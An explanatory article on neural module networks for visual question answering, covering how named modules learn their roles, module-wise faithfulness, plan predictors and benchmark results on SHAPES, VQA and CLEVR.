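# Neural module networks: training modules for named sub-tasks and checking what each one does

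## What a neural module network is, and how a module gets a role

A neural module network is a neural network that a program assembles for each question or task from a set of smaller networks called modules. Each module is named for a sub-task, such as finding trucks or naming a colour, and can be reused in many different networks. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced the design in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), where they used it to answer questions about images. The conference version appeared in 2016 as *Neural Module Networks*.

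Suppose the question is "what color is the truck?" The system turns it into the expression

`classify[color](attend[truck])`

and runs it from the inside out. The module attend[truck] takes the image and should mark the places where there is a truck. The module classify[color] takes the image together with those marks and should name the colour of whatever lies under them. An expression of this kind is a *plan*: it states which modules run and how they connect. Papers also call it a layout or a program. A module's *role* is the sub-task it should perform, going by its name and its place in the plans.

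The "should" in those sentences describes intended behavior, which training doesn't guarantee because the training images for attend[truck] never have the truck outlined. The module has to learn its role from the plans it appears in.

The task is called visual question answering. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, defined it in the form most researchers adopted. The system receives an image and a free-form question in ordinary language, and it answers in ordinary language. They collected about 760,000 questions on roughly 250,000 images and had ten people answer each question. A system gets full marks for an answer that at least three of the ten people gave. Nearly nine in ten answers are a single word. The score depends only on the answer, so a system that says "red" for the wrong reason scores the same as one that located the truck the question asked about.

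*Learning to Reason with Neural Module Networks*, a blog post from Berkeley's AI laboratory (BAIR), gives the original reason for splitting the work among modules. A single fixed network did well when the question was about the main object in a picture. It did badly when it had to find a blue cylinder, then find the other object of the same size, then name that object's colour; the network in the post answered with the most common colour in the image. This reason is weaker now that general vision-language models routinely answer questions about images, although *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) still lists visual hallucination and brittle grounding among their failures. The better reason to build a module network today is the plan, which sets out the steps in a form that a person can read and perhaps check.

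### Learning from the final answer

The marks that attend[truck] produces form an *attention map*. For each location on a grid laid over the picture, an image-processing network first computes a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. The attention map then assigns one number to each location, high where the location matters and low elsewhere. In the captioning system from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), these numbers are positive and sum to one, so the network can use them to take a weighted average of the feature vectors. The maps in the 2015 module network need not sum to one, so their total can also carry information, such as whether the image contains a truck.

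Training starts from arbitrary settings of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. For each training question, the assembled network outputs a probability for every possible answer. The loss measures the network's error. It is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is zero when that probability is 1 and large when it is close to 0. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how the loss would change if each weight in every module changed slightly. Training then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of examples. Training is called *end-task supervision* when the only targets are final answers.

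The signal does reach attend[truck], but indirectly. The arithmetic is easiest to see in the next version of the system, from Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, where the module that names a property first averages the image features under the map. Write vₖ for the feature vector at location k and hₖ for the map's value there. The average is

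v̄ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v̄, then the derivative of the loss with respect to hₖ is the dot product g · vₖ. So training raises the map at locations whose features would have made the right answer more likely and lowers it elsewhere.

If a photograph shows a red truck in front of a red barn and the question asks the truck's color, the right answer is "red", and training increases the module's attention to the barn about as much as to the truck. The module needs other photographs, such as one of a white truck in front of a red barn, to learn to tell the two apart. Training never compares the module's attention map with the outline of a truck.

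### How a name becomes a role

The name does less than one might expect. Andreas and colleagues stressed in 2015 that the labels on their modules are "a notational convenience". The cat-finding module does not start out as a cat recogniser, and it could as well become a recogniser of couches or dogs. Rename attend[truck] to attend[x17] in every plan, and training in that design would produce the same network. (Later systems often feed the module a vector for the word, which gives the word itself some influence.)

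A module's name determines which weights it uses. Every plan that contains attend[truck] runs the same weights, and the update to those weights follows the sum of the gradients from all the questions with such plans. On the VQA training questions, the 2015 system had 1,995 modules and 66,549 different plans, so a module for a common word had to work in a great many plans.

Reusing a module across different questions should push it towards one job. Suppose instead that the only training questions about trucks were about their colour, and that the colour module served no other questions. Given enough capacity, attend[truck] could then work out the colour itself and encode it in its map, with a bright top-left corner for red and a bright top-right corner for white. The module classify[color] would only have to decode the corners. The answers would be right even though the map didn't show where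 the truck was.

If attend[truck] and classify[color] were trained only on "what color is the truck?", the map passed between them could encode the truck's colour instead of its location. That code would fail if training also included "where is the truck?", with the plan classify[where](attend[truck]), because a map that encodes only the colour doesn't help name a place. Adding "what color is the cat?" would require classify[color] to handle maps from attend[cat] too, so both attend modules would have to use the same code. Each added plan rules out some of the arrangements that earlier plans allowed, and a map that highlights the truck's location is one of the few outputs of attend[truck] that works for all of them.

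Performing its named role is one of the few ways a module can produce right answers, but it isn't the only one. A map that covers a truck's bodywork but misses the wheels still leads to the right answer to both truck questions. So might a map that spills over onto the road, if the trucks in the training images are nearly always on one. Sharing weights narrows the set of behaviours that give right answers, but how far depends on which plans and images the training set contains. I think this gives us reason to expect roles to emerge, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

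The same scheme works for an agent, such as a game character or a simulated robot, that acts in an environment. The agent's *policy* maps the environment's current state to a probability for each available action. The environment returns a number called the *reward*, and training aims to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) gave each task an ordered list of named sub-tasks. Making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so both tasks use the same get-wood module, a sub-policy that chooses the agent's actions during that sub-task. The agent gets a reward only when it finishes the whole task, and nobody tells it what "get wood" means. Training uses the final reward as it used the final answer in the truck example, and the gradient for a shared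 sub-policy is again a sum, here over all the tasks that use it.

*Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that question-answering modules and sub-policies fit together differently. Question-answering modules nest like mathematical functions, with one module's output becoming the next one's input. Sub-policies run in sequence, each controlling the agent until it stops and the next takes over.

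### Where the idea came from

The plans come from semantic parsing, which translates sentences into logical expressions that a computer can evaluate, typically against a database. In most of that work, people fixed the basic functions in advance. Module networks kept the expressions without fixing the functions' meanings in advance. Andreas and colleagues noted that in the 2016 question-answering system, the behaviour of the basic functions is unknown at the outset. Earlier networks also adapted their shape to their input. Recurrent networks grow with the length of a sentence and recursive networks can follow its grammatical tree, but both apply one kind of unit repeatedly, whereas a module network mixes several. The work on agents draws on hierarchical reinforcement learning, which builds long behaviours out of shorter ones. Andreas and colleagues trace their sub-policies to the options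 framework that Sutton and colleagues described in 1999, and compare their method with Parr and Russell's hierarchical abstract machines, in which a programmer writes the outline of a policy and learning fills in the details. Andreas's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Language* (2018), applies one idea, that "the right primitive functions are those we can describe with words", to both question answering and acting.

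### Divided wiring, divided labour, and keeping to the name

People who call a network modular may have any of three claims in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A network has *structural modularity* when its wiring divides it into parts, with many connections inside each part and few between parts. Anyone can confirm this by inspecting the design, and a module network has it by construction.

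*Functional specialisation* is a division of labour in which a part does one sub-task and not the others. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) defines a function as specialised to the extent that it consistently draws on only one component of the system. Dividing a network into structurally separate parts does not guarantee that they will specialise, as a counterexample from a toy network shows. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) joined two networks of 25 neurons each, gave each its own image of a handwritten digit, and varied the fraction p of possible connections between them. The task required the two halves to exchange roughly one bit of information. Their measure of structural modularity, Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p), reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between the halves.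 Even with Q above 0.4, which means fewer than one in nine of the possible connections were present, the halves specialised only weakly.

*Module-wise faithfulness* is a stricter standard than specialisation. It means that each module's output is what its role requires. The term comes from *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020). A module named attend[truck] that reliably marks wheels and nothing else is highly specialised, but it is not faithful, because its role is to mark trucks.

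In one example, a system has to judge whether the sentence "all the dogs are black" is true of a pair of images. The plan counts the output of find[dogs], counts what remains after filter[black], and compares the two numbers. An ordinary module network correctly answered false, but its find[dogs] module missed one of the dogs. A single module was doing both the finding and the filtering. Such errors were common under end-task supervision.

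Interpretability depends on faithfulness. The plan for the truck question reads like an explanation in which the system found the truck and then named its colour. If attend[truck] actually marked the barn, that explanation is false, even when the answer is right. When the system makes a mistake, someone who trusts the names will look for the fault in the wrong module. Structural modularity doesn't prevent this, and specialisation helps only if somebody has found out what each module specialises in.

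Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a related distinction between a plausible explanation, which convinces people, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case. They also hold that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. People could easily make that claim about a module network with a tidy plan.

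Jacovi and Goldberg would object, however, to how Subramanian and colleagues verify a module's role. Module-wise faithfulness compares a module's output with what human annotators marked as correct, and Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-provided labels in any test of faithfulness because such labels measure what people think the model ought to do. The objection has less force against module networks than against most systems, because "truck" is a human concept and people are the right judges of whether a map lies on a truck. But it does expose a gap in the method, since a perfect map from attend[truck] doesn't show that classify[color] uses it. That module also receives the image and could get the colour from there. Testing this would require moving the map onto the barn and seeing whether the answer changes.

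## Building a network from named modules

In the 2015 system, fixed rules turn each question into a plan, and training determines what the modules in the plan do.

Andreas and colleagues used five types of module. In a name such as attend[truck], "attend" is the type and "truck" is the instance. All attend modules have the same architecture, but attend[truck] and attend[cat] have separate weights. The modules exchange three kinds of data: the image (a grid of feature vectors), attention maps, and labels (a probability for every possible answer).

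| Type | Input | Output | Computation | Example of a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | map | one weight vector applied at every location | attend[dog] marks dogs |
| re-attend | map | map | two fully connected layers with ReLU, the first with 32 outputs | re-attend[above] moves the marked region up |
| combine | two maps | map | stack the maps, then a convolution and ReLU | combine[except] keeps what only the first map marks |
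| classify | image and map | label | average the features under the map, then a fully connected layer and softmax | classify[color] names the colour of the marked region |
| measure | map | label | fully connected layer, ReLU, fully connected layer, softmax | measure[is] reports whether the map marks anything |

A fully connected layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs, while a convolution applies the same few weights at every location. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one.

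An attend module only computes a dot product at each location in the image. Its map at location k has the value w · vₖ, where w is the module's weight vector and vₖ is the feature vector at that location. Most of the processing needed to recognise a truck happens in the image network that computes the features.

A module's inputs also limit what it can do outside its role. Re-attend, combine and measure never receive the image, so if attend[truck] misses a truck, measure[is] cannot find it. Classify receives the image only as an average weighted by the attention map, so a map spread over the whole picture would give it an average of everything there.

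In the 2016 conference version, Andreas and colleagues renamed three of the types: attend became find, re-attend became transform, and classify became describe.

### From a sentence to a plan

The system starts with a dependency parse, which shows which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others. The Stanford Parser, an off-the-shelf program, produces it. *Neural Module Networks for Visual Question Answering* shows the parser's output for "what color is the truck?", in which "truck" is the subject of "be", "color" is its object, "what" depends on "color", and "the" depends on "truck". The parser also reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "kites" becomes "kite" and "were" becomes "be". Otherwise attend[kite] and attend[kites] would be two modules with separate weights, each trained on fewer questions.

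Next, the system keeps only the part of the parse near the question word and drops articles and auxiliary verbs, which leaves a short query. The truck question becomes color(truck), and asking whether there is a circle beside a square becomes is(circle, next-to(square)). This step can remove much of a question's content. For example, "what is standing in the field?" becomes what(stand), which omits the field. How much the system keeps depends on the dataset. Andreas and colleagues found that fairly simple queries worked best for photographs.

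The structure of the query then fixes the type of every module:

- A word with nothing nested inside it becomes an attend module.
- An inner word with one argument becomes re-attend, and one with two arguments becomes combine.
- The outermost word becomes measure for a yes-or-no question and classify for any other.

Under these rules, color(truck) becomes classify[color](attend[truck]). The plans Andreas and colleagues print don't quite follow them. A "how many" question ends in measure[count], although its answer is a number. "Is the bus full of passengers?" becomes measure[is](combine[and](attend[bus], attend[full])), although the question doesn't contain the "and" that joins the two maps.

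A person could also write the query instead of using the parser. Andreas and colleagues imagine someone searching an image database with IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog)), which the trained modules would run. This would work only if each module had learned to do the sub-task it is named for, because the training questions might never have produced that query.

### A worked example

For "is there a red shape above a circle?" the plan has five modules:

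`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Take a picture with four shapes on a 3 × 3 grid. The picture and all the numbers below are made up.

```
   .              red triangle    .
   green square   blue circle     .
   red square     .               .
```

If every module performs its role, these maps pass between them:

```
attend[red]       attend[circle]    re-attend[above]   combine[and]
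0.0  0.9  0.0     0.0  0.1  0.0     0.1  0.9  0.0      0.0  0.8  0.0
0.1  0.1  0.0     0.1  0.9  0.0     0.0  0.0  0.0      0.0  0.0  0.0
0.8  0.0  0.0     0.0  0.0  0.0     0.0  0.0  0.0      0.0  0.0  0.0
```

The two attend modules mark the red shapes and the circle. Then re-attend[above] moves every value in the circle map up one row, so that the high value lies on the cell above the circle. The combine[and] module here adds the shifted map to the red map cell by cell, subtracts 1 from each sum and replaces negative results with zero, which a convolution followed by ReLU can do. Only the top middle cell ends up above zero, at 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

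Finally, measure[is] adds up the map and gets 0.8. Suppose it has learned to score "yes" by multiplying the sum by 10 and subtracting 4, and to always give "no" a score of 0. "Yes" then scores 4, which softmax turns into a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or about 0.98. If the triangle had been green, the combined map would have been all zeros and the probability of "yes" about 0.02. The red square in the corner makes no difference because it isn't above a circle.

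A quite different set of modules would give the same answer. If attend[red] marked circles, attend[circle] marked red shapes, and re-attend[above] moved everything *down* a row, the plan would test for a circle below a red shape. A picture contains one exactly when it contains a red shape above a circle, so no number of pictures would expose the swap if this were the only training question. Adding the question "is a red shape blue?" would expose it. The plan for that question is measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], attend[blue])), and the swapped modules would answer "yes" whenever the picture contained a blue circle.

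### Training the modules together

Training adjusts all the modules jointly. Computers train fastest on batches of examples that need the same operations, but each question may need a different network, so Andreas and colleagues grouped questions whose plans have the same structure. For example, "What color is the cat?" and "Where is the truck?" can share a batch because both use an attend module followed by a classify module.

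Some modules come up far more often than others, which makes it hard to choose a step size for training. For example, many questions use classify[color], but few use attend[llama]. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size. A step size small enough to keep classify[color] stable leaves attend[llama] close to its random starting weights, while one large enough to train attend[llama] makes classify[color] unstable. Andreas and colleagues got substantially better results from optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight separately. They used AdaDelta, which sets each weight's step size from that weight's past gradients and updates. This also saved them from searching for a good step size.

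However, an adaptive optimiser can't make up for a lack of training questions. If attend[llama] occurs in only a handful of plans, the optimiser gives it larger steps, but so few questions do little to stop it from learning to find something other than llamas. The rarest modules are therefore likely to be the least reliable.

### Results on synthetic pictures

Most questions people ask about photographs need only one or two facts from the picture. To test longer chains of modules, Andreas and colleagues created SHAPES, a set of 244 questions and 15,616 images, or 64 images per question. Each image shows coloured shapes on a 3 × 3 grid, and each question involves two to four attributes, object types or relationships. Every answer is yes or no, and always giving the more common one scores 63.0%.

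The module network scored 90.6% overall, and the baseline scored 65.3%. The baseline was a single fixed network that received the image as well as the question and was built around an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word. On questions whose plans need five or six modules, the baseline scored 62.5% and 61.7% respectively, exactly what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

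The two systems didn't start with the same information, though. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) point out that SHAPES comes with a correct parse of every question, which the 2015 system needed both in training and at test. The baseline had to learn how the questions were structured from 244 sentences. The 90.6% therefore measures how well the modules work when the plans are right, and is no evidence about the parser. The remaining errors also come from the modules, since Hu and colleagues trained modules of a different design on the same plans and got every test question right.

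In another run, Andreas and colleagues took every six-module question out of the training set. The network still scored 89.7% on six-module questions at test, against 85.2% when training had included them. I wouldn't read much into the increase, because the averages imply that only about one question in seven had six modules. (The score for four-module questions in this run, 97.7%, may be a misprint: with the mix of question lengths that the other results imply, it would put the overall score near 93%, and the paper gives 90.8%.)

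The network could answer longer questions because the parse supplied the longer plan and every module in that plan had already appeared in shorter plans. This is evidence that the modules are reusable, but it comes from a test of length alone, which is easier than the later tests that hold out particular combinations of words.

### Results on photographs, and a second route to the answer

Andreas and colleagues used the VQA dataset for photographs. They took image features from a pretrained network and kept its weights fixed. The plans had at most four modules, and none used re-attend.

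The full system also contained an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units that processed the whole question and produced its own probability for every answer. Andreas and colleagues added it for two reasons. First, the parser discards grammar that can affect the answer. "What is flying?" and "what are flying?" both become what(fly), but the answers should be "kite" and "kites". Second, some answers are good guesses whatever the image shows. For example, "brown" is a more sensible guess than "green" for the colour of a bear in a poor image.

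These are the scores on the VQA development test, in per cent:

| System | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules alone | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| LSTM alone, without the image | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| LSTM with the image, no modules | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Modules and LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

The modules alone did worse in every category than a network that never received the picture. For comparison, people scored 83.3%, according to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the field.

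Overall, the modules and their plans beat an LSTM with image features and no modules by 1.1 points. On the "other" questions, which mostly ask for an object or an attribute, the combined system scored 39.3%, the LSTM with image features 36.4%, and the question-only LSTM 26.6%, so much of the gain over the question-only LSTM came from having the image. On yes-or-no questions, the combined system did slightly worse than the question-only LSTM. Andreas and colleagues attributed this to overfitting and suggested redesigning the measure module.

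The LSTM gives the system a second route to the answer, and the plan doesn't describe it. The system takes a weighted geometric average of the two sets of probabilities, which one can write as

p(y) ∝ m(y)^α · q(y)^(1−α)

Here m(y) is the modules' probability for answer y, q(y) is the LSTM's, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the question and the image. Suppose a photograph shows a black bear, and attend[bear] marks it perfectly. The modules give "black" 0.6 and "brown" 0.3, while the LSTM gives "black" 0.05 and "brown" 0.9. (These numbers are also made up.) If α is one half, "brown" scores three times as high as "black", so the plan doesn't explain the answer even though both modules worked correctly. The LSTM could also hide a module's mistake. If the bear were brown and attend[bear] marked a tree instead, the LSTM could still make the final answer correct.

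The second route also changes what the modules learn. If y* is the correct answer and α stays fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the modules' score for y* is −α(1 − p(y*)). When the LSTM has already raised p(y*) to 0.95, the modules get about a twentieth of the signal they would get if p(y*) were near zero. So they learn little from questions whose answers the LSTM can guess. This helps them learn mainly from questions that need the picture, but a large training set can hold far fewer useful examples for a module than its size suggests.

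In the conference version, Andreas and colleagues combined the two routes earlier, adding the LSTM's output to the output of the plan's last module before the final layers, so the modules have no separate answer to inspect. In the 2015 arrangement, a builder can at least make the LSTM's probabilities all equal and count how many answers change.

Results in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) give an indication of how much the LSTM's guesses mattered. The paper rearranged the VQA data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For example, "white" and "red" were frequent answers to "what color" questions in training, while "black" was the most frequent at test. The accuracy of the module network with its LSTM dropped from 54.8% on the original split to 29.6% on the new one, and from 51.6% to 27.5% with the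 second version of the dataset. On yes-or-no questions in the first version, it fell to 38.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, as one would expect of a system repeating answers that were common in training.

Agrawal and colleagues suspected the LSTM, but they didn't test the modules without it, so their diagnosis is likely but not proven. Every other system they tested also fell sharply. The module network lost the fewest points on the first version, and it overtook an attention-based network that had beaten it on the original split. Its modules probably did use the picture, but not enough to overcome the patterns the network had learned from the questions.

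### The evidence that modules took their roles

Andreas and colleagues show attention maps that the trained system produced for two questions. In "what color is his tie?", attend[tie] marks the tie. In "is there a red shape above a circle?", the attend modules mark red shapes and circles, re-attend[above] moves the attention up, and combine[and] picks out the overlap. From these maps and the SHAPES scores, they conclude that joint training "correctly allocates responsibilities among modules". On a slide in their talk on the system, they attribute this entirely to context, meaning the plans in which a module occurs.

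Two examples are weak evidence for a claim about a system with 1,995 modules for photographs alone. Andreas and colleagues didn't score the maps against the objects they should mark, although later researchers did this with other module networks. The SHAPES results are better evidence. There, the measure module never receives the image, so the maps have to contain the information it needs, and the same modules have to work in 164 different plans. The system seems unlikely to have scored 90.6% if most of its modules were doing something unrelated to their names.

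In one of the printed mistakes, however, the system answered yes to "is a red shape blue?" Each shape has one colour, so attend[red] and attend[blue] should never mark the same place, and the answer should always be no. At least one of the four modules in that plan failed, but the answer doesn't show which. The two attend maps might have overlapped, combine[and] might have kept a region that only one of them marked, or measure[is] might have output yes for an empty map.

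For some modules, it isn't even clear what correct behavior would be. The parser turned the question "where does the tabby cat watch a horse eating hay?" into classify[where](attend[watch]), which leaves out the cat, the horse and the hay. The name attend[watch] doesn't specify whether the module should mark the animal that is watching or the one being watched, so nobody could say whether the module was faithful. The system answered "pen" when the correct answer was "barn", and Andreas and colleagues count this among the answers that are plausible in advance but unrelated to the image.

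### Where the parser went wrong

Andreas and colleagues checked the first 50 parses in the VQA training set by hand. The parser correctly handled 80 to 90% of the questions about simple properties of objects. On more complicated questions, it tended to pick up irrelevant words. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into be(people, likely), when it should have produced is(people, work).

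An error like this harms training as well as test results. No part of a picture is "likely", but the rules still create a module attend[likely], and training adjusts its weights to help produce the right answer. The module attend[work] isn't trained on this example, though it should be. Andreas and colleagues suggested learning the plans and the modules together, and later systems train a network to predict the plan.

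The rules also suited one dataset better than others. *CLEVR* (2016) introduced computer-generated scenes with much longer questions and tested the 2016 version of the system, which still relied on a parser and hand-written rules. That version uses a simple default network when the rules find nothing they can use. It did so for 7.8% of a sample of VQA questions and 28.9% of a sample of CLEVR questions.

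Hu and colleagues found that the original parsing method didn't work on CLEVR at all, so they gave the 2015 modules plans derived from the programs that had generated the questions. The modules then scored 72.1%, against 68.5% for an attention-based network without plans. The gap was much wider on questions that compare an attribute of two objects, such as shape, where the modules scored 74 to 81% and the network 51 to 55%. The network was better at naming the colour of a single object, scoring 81% against the modules' 68.9%. Good plans helped most on questions that take several steps, where the parser was least reliable.

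## Choosing who writes the plan: a parser, a trained predictor or a language model

To avoid the parser's mistakes, later builders replaced it, at first with a network trained alongside the modules and, since 2022, usually with a large language model. The choice determines how much labelled data the builder needs. It also affects how far a reader can trust the plan as an account of what the system did, because a plan writer and modules trained together can compensate for each other's faults.

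### Scoring a few candidate plans

The smallest change is to generate several candidate plans from the parse, instead of one, and train a small network to choose among them, as Andreas and colleagues did in their 2016 dynamic module network.

For "What cities are in Georgia?", the parse yields two fragments. The noun becomes find[city]. The phrase becomes relate[in](lookup[Georgia]), where lookup goes straight to the database entry for a proper name and relate moves the attention from Georgia to the things in it. The system forms every subset of the fragments, joins each subset with an and module, and puts either describe or a yes-or-no module on top. Two fragments have three non-empty subsets, so this question gets six candidates. The right one is describe applied to

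`and(find[city], relate[in](lookup[Georgia]))`

To score a candidate plan z for a question x, an LSTM turns the question into a vector h(x). A second vector f(z) lists features of the plan, such as how many modules of each type it has and which words they take. The score is

s(z|x) = aᵀ σ(B h(x) + C f(z) + d)

where a, B, C and d are trained weights and σ is ReLU. Softmax turns the scores of all the candidates into probabilities p(z|x).

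Backpropagation can't train this scorer because picking one plan is a discrete choice. Scoring a plan takes little computation, but running its network on an image takes much more, so Andreas and colleagues also wanted to avoid running every candidate. They therefore used reinforcement learning. The system samples one plan, runs it, and sets the reward r to the log probability that the network gave to the right answer. The REINFORCE rule then moves the scorer's weights in the direction r · ∇log p(z|x). The modules in the sampled plan learn by backpropagation as before.

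Averaged over many samples, the push on the score of plan i is pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. As a made-up example, suppose two plans each have probability 0.5, and the first gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.1. Their rewards are the natural logs of 0.8 and 0.1, which are −0.22 and −2.30, with an average of −1.26. The push is therefore +0.52 on the first plan's score and −0.52 on the second's. Single updates are much noisier. Because the reward is never positive, each update lowers the probability of the plan just tried, and a good plan gains probability only because the updates lower bad plans more.

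This method needs no plan labels, but the reward depends on the plan and the modules together. If find[city] works well and relate[in] is still close to random, a plan that ignores Georgia can get a higher reward than one that uses relate[in]. The system will then choose that plan more often, and relate[in] will get less training.

The gains were small on VQA, where accuracy rose from 58.7% with fixed rules to 59.4%. The candidate plans that worked best there used only `find`, `and` and `describe`, so the scorer was choosing between similar plans. On GeoQA, a set of 263 questions about US geography, the score rose from 51.7% to 54.3%, or about seven questions. Choosing the plan helped more on a version of GeoQA that separates "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.9%. The scorer can only choose among plans that the parser proposes.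 In one of the printed mistakes, the system had discarded the question's verb.

### Predicting the whole plan

The end-to-end module networks that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2017 need no parser at test time. One LSTM reads the question and a second writes the plan, one module at a time. To write a nested plan as a flat sequence, the second LSTM lists each module after the modules that supply its inputs. For example, "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" needs count(relocate(find())), which becomes find, relocate, count.

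Each module in this plan receives a weighted average of the vectors for the words in the question, instead of a word in brackets. The plan predictor chooses the weights at each step. Here it should give most of the weight to "matte ball" for find and to "size" for relocate. A single find module therefore serves every noun, even a rare one such as "llama", and the system has twelve modules in all.

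The drawback is that a reader has to inspect the word weights to learn what a module was looking for, and the weights can be surprising. In one example, a find module attended to the word "right" as well as to "metallic red thing". Hu and colleagues suggest that find could concentrate on the left half of the image because the next module would look to the right of the object. That may well help accuracy, but it means find was doing part of another module's task.

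They trained the system in two stages. In the first, called *behavioural cloning*, each training question came with an expert plan, and the loss was the answer loss plus −log p(expert plan). For CLEVR, they used the same program-derived plans that they gave the 2015 modules, one for each of roughly 700,000 training questions. In the second stage, they dropped the expert plans and let the system search for better ones with REINFORCE, subtracting a running average of the loss to reduce noise in the gradient estimates.

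Accuracy on CLEVR was 78.9% after cloning and 83.7% after the search, compared with 69.0% for the system trained without any expert plans. That system scored between 49% and 54% on questions that compare an attribute of two objects, which is about chance.

Cloning also left colour comparisons at chance. Accuracy on these questions was 52.5% after the first stage and rose to 82.8% after the second. In one example, the search had added a filter module just before the final comparison. The new plan was better partly because the filter removed attention that another module had left on parts of the image with no object. A plan refined in this way lists steps that suit the trained modules, and these may differ from the steps a person would take.

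Nobody has written programs for the questions in VQA, so Hu and colleagues used a parser to produce the expert plans, which they needed only during training. Cloning these plans gave 64.2% accuracy, and the search raised this to 64.9%. Plans from a parser need no human annotation, but the predictor starts by imitating the parser's mistakes.

### How many ground-truth plans a predictor needs

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, measured how few plans are enough for training. Their system has a *program generator*, a pair of LSTMs much like Hu and colleagues' predictor, and an *execution engine* that assembles and runs the modules. They explain that learning both from answers alone is hard because the generator has to find the right plan without information about what the modules do, while the modules have to learn from plans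 that may not match the question.

They therefore trained the generator first, on a small set of ground-truth plans. They then froze it and trained the modules on the plans it predicted for all the questions, before training both parts together with REINFORCE. The system scored 88.6% on CLEVR with 9,000 ground-truth plans and 95.4% with 18,000, while a version trained on all 700,000 scored 96.9%. The best network they tested that didn't use plans scored 73.2%, and people scored 92.6% on a sample of the questions.

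CLEVR contains about 450,000 different plans, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4% of them, and the generator can't have relied on memory. However, CLEVR's questions are computer-generated from a fixed set of patterns, and people phrase things less regularly, so I would treat 18,000 as a lower bound on the number of examples needed for questions written by people.

The generator also learned habits from its examples. When Johnson and colleagues trained the system only on questions with short plans, it scored 95.9% on short questions and 55.3% on long ones, where the network without plans scored 64.3%. The predicted plans were too short. One question asked about the red rubber spheres to the left of a large red shiny cylinder, and the plan counted large red shiny cylinders. Further training on questions of both lengths, without plans and with the modules frozen, raised accuracy on long questions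 to 77.8%, so much of the fault lay in the plans. (A later test called SQOOP exposed other failures of learned plans.)

They also collected questions that people had written about CLEVR images. The system scored 54.0% on these at first and 66.6% after they retrained only the generator. The best network without plans scored 57.6%. The generator had learned, for example, to send the unfamiliar word "box" to an existing module. But the set of modules is fixed, and none can handle "What color is the object with a unique shape?" The generator still outputs a plan for such a question, with no sign that the plan is a poor fit.

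The modules' outputs can also be hard to read. Hu and colleagues' modules pass each other attention maps, which have 150 values on CLEVR and can be viewed as pictures. Johnson and colleagues gave every module the same general-purpose design so that any plan would run, and each module outputs an array of 128 × 14 × 14 numbers, or 25,088 in all. Nobody can read such an array directly, and it has ample room for information that the module's role doesn't call for. To see which objects the system was using, Johnson and colleagues had to calculate how the answer scores would change with the final array.

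### Running every module and averaging the results

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, removed the all-or-nothing choice of plan, so that backpropagation could train the whole system. The Stack network runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step:

1. A controller looks at the question and at the words it used in the previous step, and gives each of nine modules a weight. The weights are positive and sum to one.
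2. The controller also chooses which words of the question to pass to the modules, again as a weighted average.
3. Every module runs.
4. The system averages the results, using the weights from the first step.

Some modules need results from several steps earlier, so the system keeps its attention maps on a *stack*, a pile where only the top item is accessible. A module pops its inputs off the stack and pushes its output back on. For "is the cube the same colour as the thing left of the sphere?", a well-trained system might do this:

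| Step | Module with nearly all the weight | Maps on the stack afterwards, top last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find, with "cube" | cube |
| 2 | Find, with "sphere" | cube, sphere |
| 3 | Transform, with "left" | cube, thing left of the sphere |
| 4 | Compare, with "colour" | none |

Compare pops both maps and outputs a score for every answer. The final scores are the sum of the answer scores from all steps, each multiplied by its module's weight.

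An ordinary stack keeps track of its top with a whole number, which has no gradient. The Stack network uses a list p with one number for each slot, ideally 1 for the top slot and 0 for the rest. To push a map z, it shifts the 1 up by a slot and then updates the contents Aᵢ of every slot i:

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + z pᵢ

To pop a map, the system reads the sum of all the Aᵢpᵢ and shifts the pointer p back down one slot. If p is exactly 1 at the top and 0 elsewhere, this behaves like an ordinary stack. Otherwise, the system partially reads and writes several slots at once.

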